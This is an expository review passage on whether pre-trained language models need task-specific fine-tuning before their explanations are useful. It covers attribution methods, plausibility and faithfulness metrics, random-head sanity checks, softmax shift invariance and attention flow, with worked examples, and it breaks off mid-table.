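# Does a pre-trained language model need task-specific fine-tuning before its explanations are useful?

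## What counts as a useful explanation of a language model?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text or to fill a gap. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its estimates fit a large body of writing. People use these models for tasks such as sorting reviews or checking claims, and often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Nobody can find the reason by reading billions of weights, so researchers use two main kinds of explanation: scores that show which input words the answer depends on, and reasons that the model writes when asked.

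Researchers used to train a model further on labelled examples of one task before using or explaining it. General-purpose chat models made this step optional. Fine-tuning requires labelled data and computing time, and whether it improves explanations depends on the kind of training and what the explanation is for.

### One task, three kinds of training

Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair that can serve as a running example. The premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis is "There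 are ten children playing", so the correct label is contradiction.

Developers first pre-train a language model by feeding it web pages, books and code, and adjusting its weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. In symbols, they maximise Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). BERT, a widely used family of smaller models from 2018, learned to fill in hidden words instead. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

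Pre-training doesn't define the three labels, but one can still get a label from a base model. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) use a template that puts a gap between premise and hypothesis, and they compare the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" in that gap. The language-modelling head, which the model has from pre-training, scores those words. A rule called the verbaliser then converts the word to a label, such as "no" to contradiction.

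Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to treating a base model's outputs as attempts at a right answer, because pre-training rewards likely text, not correct text. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model may reasonably continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. They discuss reasoning tests, but the point seems to apply to explanations too. When a base model continues a sentence after "because", it produces a likely continuation, and nothing in its training ties that continuation to whatever produced the label.

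Instruction tuning is further training on requests of many kinds, each paired with a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token, but training reduces its error only on the tokens of the response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. To test it on inference, they removed every inference dataset from the mixture, then gave the model the task as a request in plain words with no worked examples, which is called zero-shot use. Few-shot use adds a few worked examples, either in the prompt or as training data that changes the weights. Developers of chat models usually add preference tuning, which makes responses that people prefer more probable relative to ones they reject.

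General and task-specific fine-tuning are harder to distinguish outside such experiments. When Wei and colleagues held out a different group of tasks, their training mixture included inference data, and a commercial chat model may well have been trained on some too.

Task-specific fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using labelled examples of one task, here thousands of premise–hypothesis pairs. With a BERT-style model, researchers usually replace the language-modelling head with a task head, a new last layer with one output per label. With a chat model, they can keep the old head and train the model to produce the label word.

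Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the newer experiments use a shortcut, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

h = W₀a + BAa

where B and A are thin matrices and only they change. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trainable numbers as r(n_in + n_out), against n_in × n_out for the full matrix, with r the small inner dimension. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that makes 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

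The terminology in this literature is confusing. Fayyaz and colleagues use "pre-trained" to describe instruction-tuned models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat. They compare an instruction-tuned model with the same model after task-specific fine-tuning, and do not include a base model in the comparison.

### Where the explanations come from

An attribution is a score for each input word, computed from the model's internals or from its responses to altered inputs. The symbol f denotes the model's score for the label in question, and eᵢ denotes the vector (list of numbers) that represents word i inside the model.

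Attention weights are the cheapest source, since the model computes them anyway. At each layer a transformer, the design behind all of these models, updates the representation of one word by mixing in information from the others. The share that word i takes from word j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where q and k are vectors of length d that the model derives from the words. A model has many layers and, within each, several parallel sets of these weights called heads, so someone has to choose which to report. Zhou and colleagues take the last layer at the position where the model predicts the label, average over heads, and rescale so that the scores of the task's own words sum to one.

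Gradient saliency measures how strongly f would react to a tiny change in the word's vector: sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the vector itself, sᵢ = eᵢ·∂f/∂eᵢ, so the size of the word's representation counts as well as the model's sensitivity to it. Both look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input b to the real one:

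sᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(e − b))/∂eᵢ dt

Shapley values come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output f when that word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words can be added to an empty text. In an invented example, a model's probability of "positive" is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.90 for "good", 0.50 for "day" and 0.95 for "good day". "Good" adds 0.40 if it is added first and 0.45 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.425. "Day" adds 0 if first and 0.05 if second, so its value is 0.025. The two values sum to 0.45, the difference in probability between the full text and the empty one. Twenty words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so in practice researchers sample some of them.

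Self-explanations need no access to the model's weights. Fayyaz and colleagues give the model the two sentences and the label and ask for the most important words. They either let the model decide how many to list or ask for exactly k, the number of words people marked for that input, so that a list's length alone doesn't affect its score. The instruction-tuned model can also answer in free text. For a pair in which an adult "holds a stick" and is then said to walk away "empty-handed", a person wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A model's free-text explanation has the same form, and may include a common-sense step that a list of input words can't express.

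### Plausible, faithful, predictive

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers measure it as agreement with the reasons people give, and some call it human alignment. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output.

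For example, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier classifier that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A faithful explanation has to cite those words, and will look absurd because no person would cite them. An explanation that cited "church" would look sensible but be false.

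Inference data have similar problems. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It got 67% of the labels right on SNLI, the standard inference dataset, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear in contradictions, since being asleep rules out almost any other activity, and "outdoors" appears in entailments. A model trained on these labels can learn these word patterns along with the task. Task-specific fine-tuning could therefore improve a model's accuracy while making its real reasons less like those a person would give, and a faithful explanation should then be less plausible.

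A more practical criterion is simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has observers predict the model's behaviour before and after they see explanations, and looks at the gain, because an observer who knows the subject can often guess the model's answer unaided. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation and not their own knowledge of the world. Replacing people with a language model makes the test cheap, but that model can bypass the explanation too, which is the concern of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

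Helping people does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and would make better decisions, although every highlight is arbitrary. By contrast, Madsen and colleagues cite a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023), which found that people thought models' explanations of themselves very convincing, but that how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with their simulatability.

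### Scoring a list against human reasons

To measure plausibility one needs a human rationale, the set of words a person gives as the reason for a label. Three datasets with such rationales recur in the experiments:

- e-SNLI adds highlighted words and a written reason to the inference pairs of SNLI.
- FEVER asks whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim, and its rationales mark the part of the evidence that settles the matter.
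- MedicalBios has 100 short biographies whose subjects belong to one of five medical occupations, with the words that give the occupation away.

For the soccer pair, the human rationale is {five, ten}. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that people also chose, recall (R) is the share of the people's words that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Fayyaz and colleagues report the words that three instruction-tuned models listed for this pair, and the scores can be calculated from those lists.

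| Model | Words listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | five, children, ten, children | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | children, playing | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | children, ten | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Mistral's list scores higher because it contains both numbers, even though half of it is padding. With lists this short, small counting conventions affect the scores. Counting the repeated "children" only once would give Mistral's list a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80.

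Human rationales are a less exact standard than the decimals in agreement scores suggest. Camburu and colleagues let their annotators highlight only hypothesis words in neutral pairs, so an explanation that includes any premise word there automatically loses precision. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023), the source of the MedicalBios rationales, annotators marked 8 words on average when asked why a person was, say, a surgeon, and 4 when asked why the person was a surgeon and not a physician. A model's list can match one of these rationales well and the other badly. Agreement also depends on which label is being explained, and Fayyaz and colleagues use explanations for the correct label when they measure plausibility, even where the model would have answered something else.

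An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what words picked at random would score. Picking 2 of the 13 words in the soccer pair at random gives an expected precision and recall of 2/13 each, about 0.15. This baseline rises as people mark more words. Using 100 random draws, Fayyaz and colleagues estimate it at 0.27 for e-SNLI, 0.34 for FEVER and 0.22 for MedicalBios. An F1 of 0.33 is therefore modestly better than chance on MedicalBios but no better than chance on FEVER.

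The score expected by chance also depends on the formula. Zhou and colleagues measure plausibility by average precision, which ranks all the words and averages the precision at each rank where a human-marked word appears. Random scores on e-SNLI reach 0.476 by that measure, so a raw score of 0.45 is below chance in their paper but above it in the other.

### Taking the words away

Researchers have no ground truth for checking whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Researchers instead rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

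The most common test replaces the words that the explanation names with a neutral marker and runs the model again. In the soccer pair, replacing "five" and "ten" leaves a premise about some number of children playing soccer and a hypothesis about some number of children playing. If the model's prediction changes from contradiction to entailment, that counts as one flip. If the prediction is still contradiction, it did not depend on the named words, or at least not on them alone. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of inputs, so 90 flips among 300 pairs give a rate of 30%. The test compares the new prediction with the model's earlier one, whether or not that was correct, and uses no human rationales. One limitation is that a model that predicts entailment for every input will never flip, however good the explanation.

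A flip is all or nothing. Where researchers can read the model's probabilities they often use two graded versions, which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define as follows, with ŷ for the label the model originally predicted:

Comprehensiveness = f(x)_ŷ − f(x without the named words)_ŷ

Sufficiency = f(x)_ŷ − f(only the named words)_ŷ

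If the probability of contradiction is 0.9 and removing "five" and "ten" lowers it to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the probability is 0.8 with only those two words as input, sufficiency is 0.1. Better explanations have higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

Comparing against random words matters here as much as it does for F1, because any damage to a sentence can change the predicted label. In tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, masking random words flipped 27% of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B's predictions on e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues used a much harder baseline, a random search that tries many random sets of words on the same input and keeps the one that scores best. It had the same computing budget as the methods it was compared with. On six text datasets, only their own search method beat it consistently, while well-known methods such as Integrated Gradients did not.

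The more serious objection is that the model never learned to handle sentences full of gaps. Hase and colleagues give an extreme example in which BERT is fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of single words, and a prediction is then explained by masking the word. The input is now a single mask, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the explanation is computed from an output that depends on the model's starting weights and the accidents of training. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have the same problem earlier, when the scores are computed, because they feed the model unnatural inputs to produce them.

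One partial remedy, from Hase and colleagues, is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This trains the model on text with gaps and lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Because it requires training, it can't help anyone who wants to test a model as it comes. Madsen and colleagues instead change the prompt, telling a chat model that some words may be redacted and allowing "unknown" as an answer. They also had models do the redacting themselves, got results much like those from automatic masking, and concluded that the masks cause no problem. That is only partly convincing, because a model can write redaction marks on request without having learned to classify text full of them.

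The objection matters especially when comparing models before and after fine-tuning, because training on intact sentences can have unintended effects on how a model responds to masked words. If the flip rate goes up, the explanation may have become better at identifying the words that matter, or the model's predictions may have become easier to change. Masking random words for the same fine-tuned model helps to distinguish these possibilities, because only the margin over the random flip rate is evidence for the explanation.

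An experiment can test whether fine-tuning makes explanations more useful only if it specifies a measure, a model and a comparison. For example, it could fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,000 e-SNLI pairs and test whether the words that Input×Gradient picks out then match human rationales better than before, as measured by F1, and whether the match improves by more than it would for random words. Using the flip rate instead of F1, a base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, or a list that the model writes instead of Input×Gradient would change the question, and the answer may well be the opposite.

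## What does an explanation describe when no task head has been trained?

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all explain the model's score for a label. A base model has no score for "contradiction" until somebody adds a way to compute one, and what an attribution describes depends on how they compute the score.

Call everything below the last layer the encoder, and let h(x) be the vector it computes for an input x. The last layer, or head, has a weight vector w_c for each label c. The label's raw score, called a logit, is

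z_c = w_c·h(x)

leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the input. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The vectors w_c can come from three places:

- A new task head starts with random numbers. If someone loads BERT as a three-way classifier and runs it on the soccer pair before any training, the vector for "contradiction" has nothing to do with contradiction. An attribution explains how the words push h(x) along an arbitrary direction.
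- With the language-modelling head and a verbaliser, w_c for contradiction is the vector that pre-training learned for "no", and an attribution explains why "no" is a likely word in the gap.
- A small head trained on a frozen encoder learns w_c from labelled examples while h(x) stays as pre-training left it. An attribution explains which words supply the features that the head found useful for the label. This is a light form of task-specific fine-tuning.

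When researchers use the language-modelling head, the word that stands for a label may have little to do with it. Zhou and colleagues tested one setting, based on an automatic prompt search, in which "alright", "except" and "watch" stand for entailment, contradiction and neutral. They trained the model's weights with that prompt, so "watch" could come to mean neutral. Without that training, an attribution for "watch" would explain only why "watch" fits the gap.

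### A random head explains a random direction

The effect of the head follows from the chain rule. Write Jᵢ for ∂h/∂eᵢ, the table of numbers that says how each coordinate of h responds to each coordinate of word i's vector. Then

∂z_c/∂eᵢ = w_c·Jᵢ

Jᵢ depends only on the encoder and the input. The head combines the rows of Jᵢ using the weights w_c, so a random w_c gives a random combination.

For example, suppose that in a toy encoder with two coordinates, "good" adds (1, 0) to h and "film" adds (0, 1), so "good film" has h = (1, 1). A trained vector for the label "positive" might be w = (2, 0.1), in which case "good" contributes 2 to the logit and "film" contributes 0.1. With the same encoder but a random w = (−0.3, 0.8), "film" ranks first with 0.8 and "good" counts against the label with −0.3.

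Both sets of scores are correct. In each set, the contributions add up exactly to the logit, which is 2.1 with the trained vector and 0.5 with the random one. The scores from the random head are a faithful explanation of a model that doesn't do the task, and a different random seed would give different scores.

### Randomising the weights on purpose

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used the same idea to test attribution methods. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. If a method describes what the model has learned, its scores should change. When Integrated Gradients scores kept their signs, the correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. When only absolute values were compared, much of the correlation remained, and the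 heatmap for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test on a BERT model fine-tuned for sentiment. They summed Integrated Gradients into one signed score per word. Randomising only the classifier layer brought the median cosine similarity with the original scores close to zero, but they used at most ten sentences.

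A larger test on text gave a less tidy result. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers with four BERT-style encoders on four datasets, then put a random head on each trained encoder. They took the top-scoring quarter of the words before and after, and divided the number of shared words by the number that appeared in either set. As a reference they made the same comparison between two classifiers whose heads had different starting weights but the same training. The averages over all 16 combinations were:

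| Attribution method | Two trained heads | Trained head and random head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient size | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

Two quarters picked at random would overlap by about 14%. Only KernelSHAP behaves as the toy case predicts, probably again because of the sign, since it gives each word a signed score. For the gradient-based methods, Zafar and colleagues used the length of each word's score vector, which discards the sign.

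If the entries of w are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared length of w·Jᵢ is σ²‖Jᵢ‖², where ‖Jᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Jᵢ. Gradient size under a random head therefore mostly measures how far a word can move h in any direction, which is information about the encoder but not about the label. The calculation is only approximate for the heads in the experiment, because they had a hidden layer. The high overlap in the table suggests that a trained head's gradient sizes also depend substantially on the encoder.

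The masking tests described earlier don't reveal this problem. Zafar and colleagues removed words in order of their score until the predicted label changed. For BERT with a random head, tested on single sentences from film reviews, this took 26% of the words in KernelSHAP's order and 49% in a random order. With the trained head, it took 22% and 61%. KernelSHAP therefore beat the random order even when the label meant nothing. Beating a random order shows that an explanation fits the model, but not that the model has learned the task. Zafar and colleagues recommend running the same measurement on an untrained model as a further baseline.

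The two classes of film-review sentences in their data were almost equally common, yet a random head scored 21% on top of BERT and 80% on top of DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of BERT. Both encoders must already have separated favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, and the random head happened to attach the labels backwards on BERT and correctly on DistilRoBERTa. Training could adjust the last two encoder layers in this experiment, and randomising the head left those layers unchanged, so the separation may come from fine-tuning and may be absent from a true base model. An untrained classifier in *More Than Words* (2021) was just as erratic, scoring 6%, 28%, 49%, 29% and 71% under five random seeds. In that dataset 71% of the texts belonged to one class, so a model that gave every text the same label would score either 29% or 71%.

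### Part of every logit has no effect on the prediction

Training the head doesn't settle everything, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Add the same vector v to the weights of every label. Each logit rises by v·h(x), and the extra factor cancels:

exp(z_c + v·h) / Σₖ exp(z_k + v·h) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

Every probability stays the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by v·Jᵢ. In the toy case, let the negative label have the vector (−1, 0.1) and take v = (0, 5):

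| | Weights for positive | Weights for negative | Difference | Probability of positive for "good film" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | (2, 0.1) | (−1, 0.1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| After adding v | (2, 5.1) | (−1, 5.1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |

The attribution for the positive logit now ranks "film" first, by 5.1 to 2, although none of the classifier's predictions have changed. The attribution for the difference between the two logits is still 3 for "good" and 0 for "film".

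Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the point more generally. Any function of the input can be added to all the logits without changing the probabilities, so the gradient of a single logit means nothing on its own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image network, where such a change altered a heatmap meant to locate a soccer ball but did not affect the heatmap computed from the probabilities.

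Logit gradients in trained networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also encode, as a by-product, what inputs of each class tend to look like. When they trained image models to strengthen this encoding, the gradients became more structured. So the shared part need not be meaningless in practice, but it isn't evidence about why the model chose one label over another.

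Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids the problem. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇p_c = p_c Σₖ p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

which is an average of the differences between label c and each label, weighted by how probable each one is, and then scaled by p_c. The shared part cancels in every term. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as defined earlier, also use probabilities and are safe for the same reason. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against running such deletion tests on logits.

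### Why this word and not that one?

Someone who wants to explain a prediction from the language-modelling head can subtract logits directly. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, do this for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two base models. Their contrastive version of Input×Gradient scores word i by

sᵢ = eᵢ·∂(q_target − q_foil)/∂eᵢ

where q is the model's output for a word, the target is the word it predicted, and the foil is an alternative that somebody chooses.

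"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary Input×Gradient usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" in particular. Asking why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why it didn't predict "walking" highlights "stop".

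The method was tested on pairs of sentences in which a known word settles a point of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random scores.

It is less clear whether this helps people, because the explanations helped readers who knew the field only slightly. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with Input×Gradient and 65.6% with its contrastive version. In the half of cases where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, the contrastive scores raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

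For the soccer pair, the corresponding explanation would subtract the logit of "yes" from the logit of "no". This removes whatever favours both words equally, such as a template that calls for a one-word answer. The result still explains a choice between two words, which is a choice between contradiction and entailment only if the base model uses "no" and "yes" that way. An untuned model may also favour one of the words whatever the input.

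### Training the head and nothing else

The best evidence on how much the head matters comes from image models. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze image encoders that had been pre-trained in several ways, then trained a single-layer head on each. They trained every head twice, using a different loss function each time.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is −log p_c, where p_c is the softmax probability of the correct label c. Binary cross-entropy treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It passes each logit through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and penalises a low value for the correct label and a high value for any other.

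The attributions were scored on grids of photographs from different classes. Each explanation was for one class, and its score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. The following results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it.

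| Pre-training method | Head trained with cross-entropy | Head trained with binary cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of pre-training. Predictions were also more stable when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring pixels. On vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 points depending on the encoder and the attribution method, while accuracy changed by at most about a point. Input×Gradient improved consistently only on a type of network built to be interpretable.

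Gairola and colleagues suspect that softmax's shift invariance affects attributions. Cross-entropy is the same for two heads that differ only by a vector added to every class's weights, whereas binary cross-entropy penalises a shared rise in the logits of the wrong labels. To illustrate, they constructed two heads with identical predictions whose attributions scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test.

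That pair proves that a shift can cause a gap of this size, but not that a shift is what separates the trained heads. The algebra gives some support to the idea that it does. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for the label vectors always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of those vectors at its random initial value, whereas binary cross-entropy trains the sum. A direct test would be to subtract the average label vector from every label vector in a head trained with cross-entropy, which changes no prediction, and measure how much of the gap closes.

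This argument isn't specific to images, but the size of the effect may be. A text has a few dozen words where a photograph has thousands of pixels, and the grid test has no exact counterpart in text, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to language models.

A smaller experiment compares a frozen encoder with a fully tuned one on text. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert classified French newspaper articles as news or opinion with CamemBERT, a French model of the BERT family. Training only a head and tuning every weight both gave an average accuracy of 96%, but the explanations differed. In one short text, the models with a frozen encoder gave more weight to the words for "policemen" and "rushed", while the fully tuned models gave more weight to the closing phrase, "according to the journalists". Attribution to a source is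 a plausible mark of news, so full tuning may have taught the encoder something about the task that the head alone couldn't extract, though a single sentence is weak evidence.

### The same data, two hundred times

The explanations in that experiment also varied less between training runs when the encoder was frozen. Bogaert and Standaert don't regard this as a solution, because all the frozen models share one encoder, which came from a single pre-training run with its own randomness. Measuring that randomness would mean repeating pre-training many times, which would take too much compute.

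Explanations can vary greatly between training runs. Zafar and colleagues describe two classifiers, trained identically except for the head's starting weights, that both labeled a review positive. The review begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn". The classifiers' lists of top words shared only "at" and "yarn". The first list also included "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", while the second included "heart", "suspense" and two fragments of "deftly".

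Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what this variation depends on. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a BERT-style model on the same examples. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the head's starting weights, the order of the examples and which units were switched off during training. They kept only models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and texts on which all of those models agreed. For each text, they correlated each model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores. The mean correlation would be 1 if all the explanations had the same pattern and about 0 if they were unrelated.

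The first task had only one possible reason for each label. Ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James". All the models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered agreement slightly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" defined the second class, the correlation for that class dropped to around 0.7. Attribution can score only the words that are present, and in those sentences the deciding word is missing.

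On real tasks, the models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics with 99.8% accuracy, and French articles into news and opinion with about 96%. The stability of the explanations also differed significantly between these two tasks, and more than it did between classes. Loncour and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts, but acknowledge that the texts also differ in length and language.

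An explanation from one fine-tuned model therefore partly reflects its random seed, though least where a few words settle the label. Some of this variation may be harmless. Relevance scores commonly start from a single logit, so they include the part shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect predictions but is influenced by the head's starting weights. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs can produce the same outputs and the same probability gradients but very different logit gradients. Repeating the comparison with differences between logits would remove the shared part and show how much disagreement remains.

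### Attention needs no head

Raw attention weights don't depend on the task head, because the encoder computes them before the head runs. Replacing a random head with a trained one, or swapping the labels, doesn't change them. One can therefore compare an untuned BERT's attention weights with human rationales.

The drawback is that the weights aren't tied to any label. For the soccer pair, they are the same whether we ask why the answer is contradiction or why it isn't entailment. Some of what they measure may not affect the label. Labelled examples can change them only by changing the encoder's parameters, as full fine-tuning does, so training a head on a frozen encoder leaves the weights unchanged.

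## Does fine-tuning move a model's attention closer to what people read?

In the clearest early test, full fine-tuning did not shift BERT's attention towards the words people look at when they do the same task. This is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it seems, because the time people spend reading a word is a poor measure of their reasons, and training can change more than attention.

### How much attention changes

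In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks, including sentiment and inference. They measured how similar the attention weights of all 144 heads were before and after training, using the same inputs. On six of the seven tasks, attention changed most in the last two of the twelve layers. Task scores rose by 35.9 points on average, but they started close to chance (49.1% on two-way sentiment, 31.7% on three-way inference) because the output layer was untrained.

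Attention is also hardest to interpret in the last layer. BERT adds a marker at the start of each text and another at the end of each sentence, and the start marker's final representation feeds the task head. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the start marker's largest last-layer weights went to the end-of-sentence markers on most tasks and to punctuation on the others. These tokens do little to explain the predicted label.

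### Attention flow on two layers

By the last layer, the position that began as "film" holds a mixture of information from the whole sentence, so a large attention weight on it doesn't show that the model used the word "film". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed tracing these weights back through the layers to the input words.

Their method treats the network as a system of pipes, with attention weights as the capacities. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a position keeps some of its own content regardless of the attention weights. To allow for this, they halve every attention weight and add 0.5 to the capacity of the pipe that connects a position to itself. The score of an input word is the largest amount that could flow between it and the starting marker in the top layer.

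As an invented example, take a two-layer model reading "good film". In the first layer, every position gives 0.2 of its attention to the marker, 0.6 to "good" and 0.2 to "film". In the second layer, the marker gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to "good" and 0.6 to "film". After the adjustment, the capacities are:

| Middle position | Pipe to the top marker | Pipe to input word "good" | Pipe to input word "film" |
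| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "film" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. The flow for "good" is therefore min(0.6, 0.3) + min(0.1, 0.8) + min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.7, and the flow for "film" is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Last-layer attention ranks "film" first, but attention flow ranks "good" first because all three middle positions attended heavily to "good". In deeper networks, paths share pipes, so a maximum-flow algorithm is needed to find the largest total flow.

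Now suppose fine-tuning reverses the top layer's attention, so that the marker gives 0.6 to "good" and 0.2 to "film". The flow for "good" is still 0.7 and the flow for "film" falls to 0.3, so the words rank in the same order as before. Attention flow can therefore hide the kind of change that Kovaleva and colleagues observed.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their method, attention flow, on a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. At the top layer, the correlation with these effects was 0.70 for attention flow and 0.29 for raw attention. On a DistilBERT model fine-tuned for sentiment, however, the correlation with input gradients was only 0.14 for attention flow and 0.09 for raw attention. Attention flow improves on raw attention, but in a model like BERT it may still be a poor guide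 to what determines the label.

### Twelve readers, two tasks

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, compared the models' attention with human eye movements from the ZuCo dataset. Twelve native English speakers read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to identify relations between the things mentioned. For each word, the researchers averaged the total time that each reader's eyes rested on it.

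They computed attention flow and the average attention over the last layer's heads for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three models from 2018 and 2019. They also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on each task, five times each, after removing the ZuCo sentences from the training data. The table gives Spearman correlations between attention and reading time, averaged over sentences. A Spearman correlation compares only the words' ranks on the two measures.

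| Word scores | Sentiment, untuned | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Relations, untuned | Relations, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
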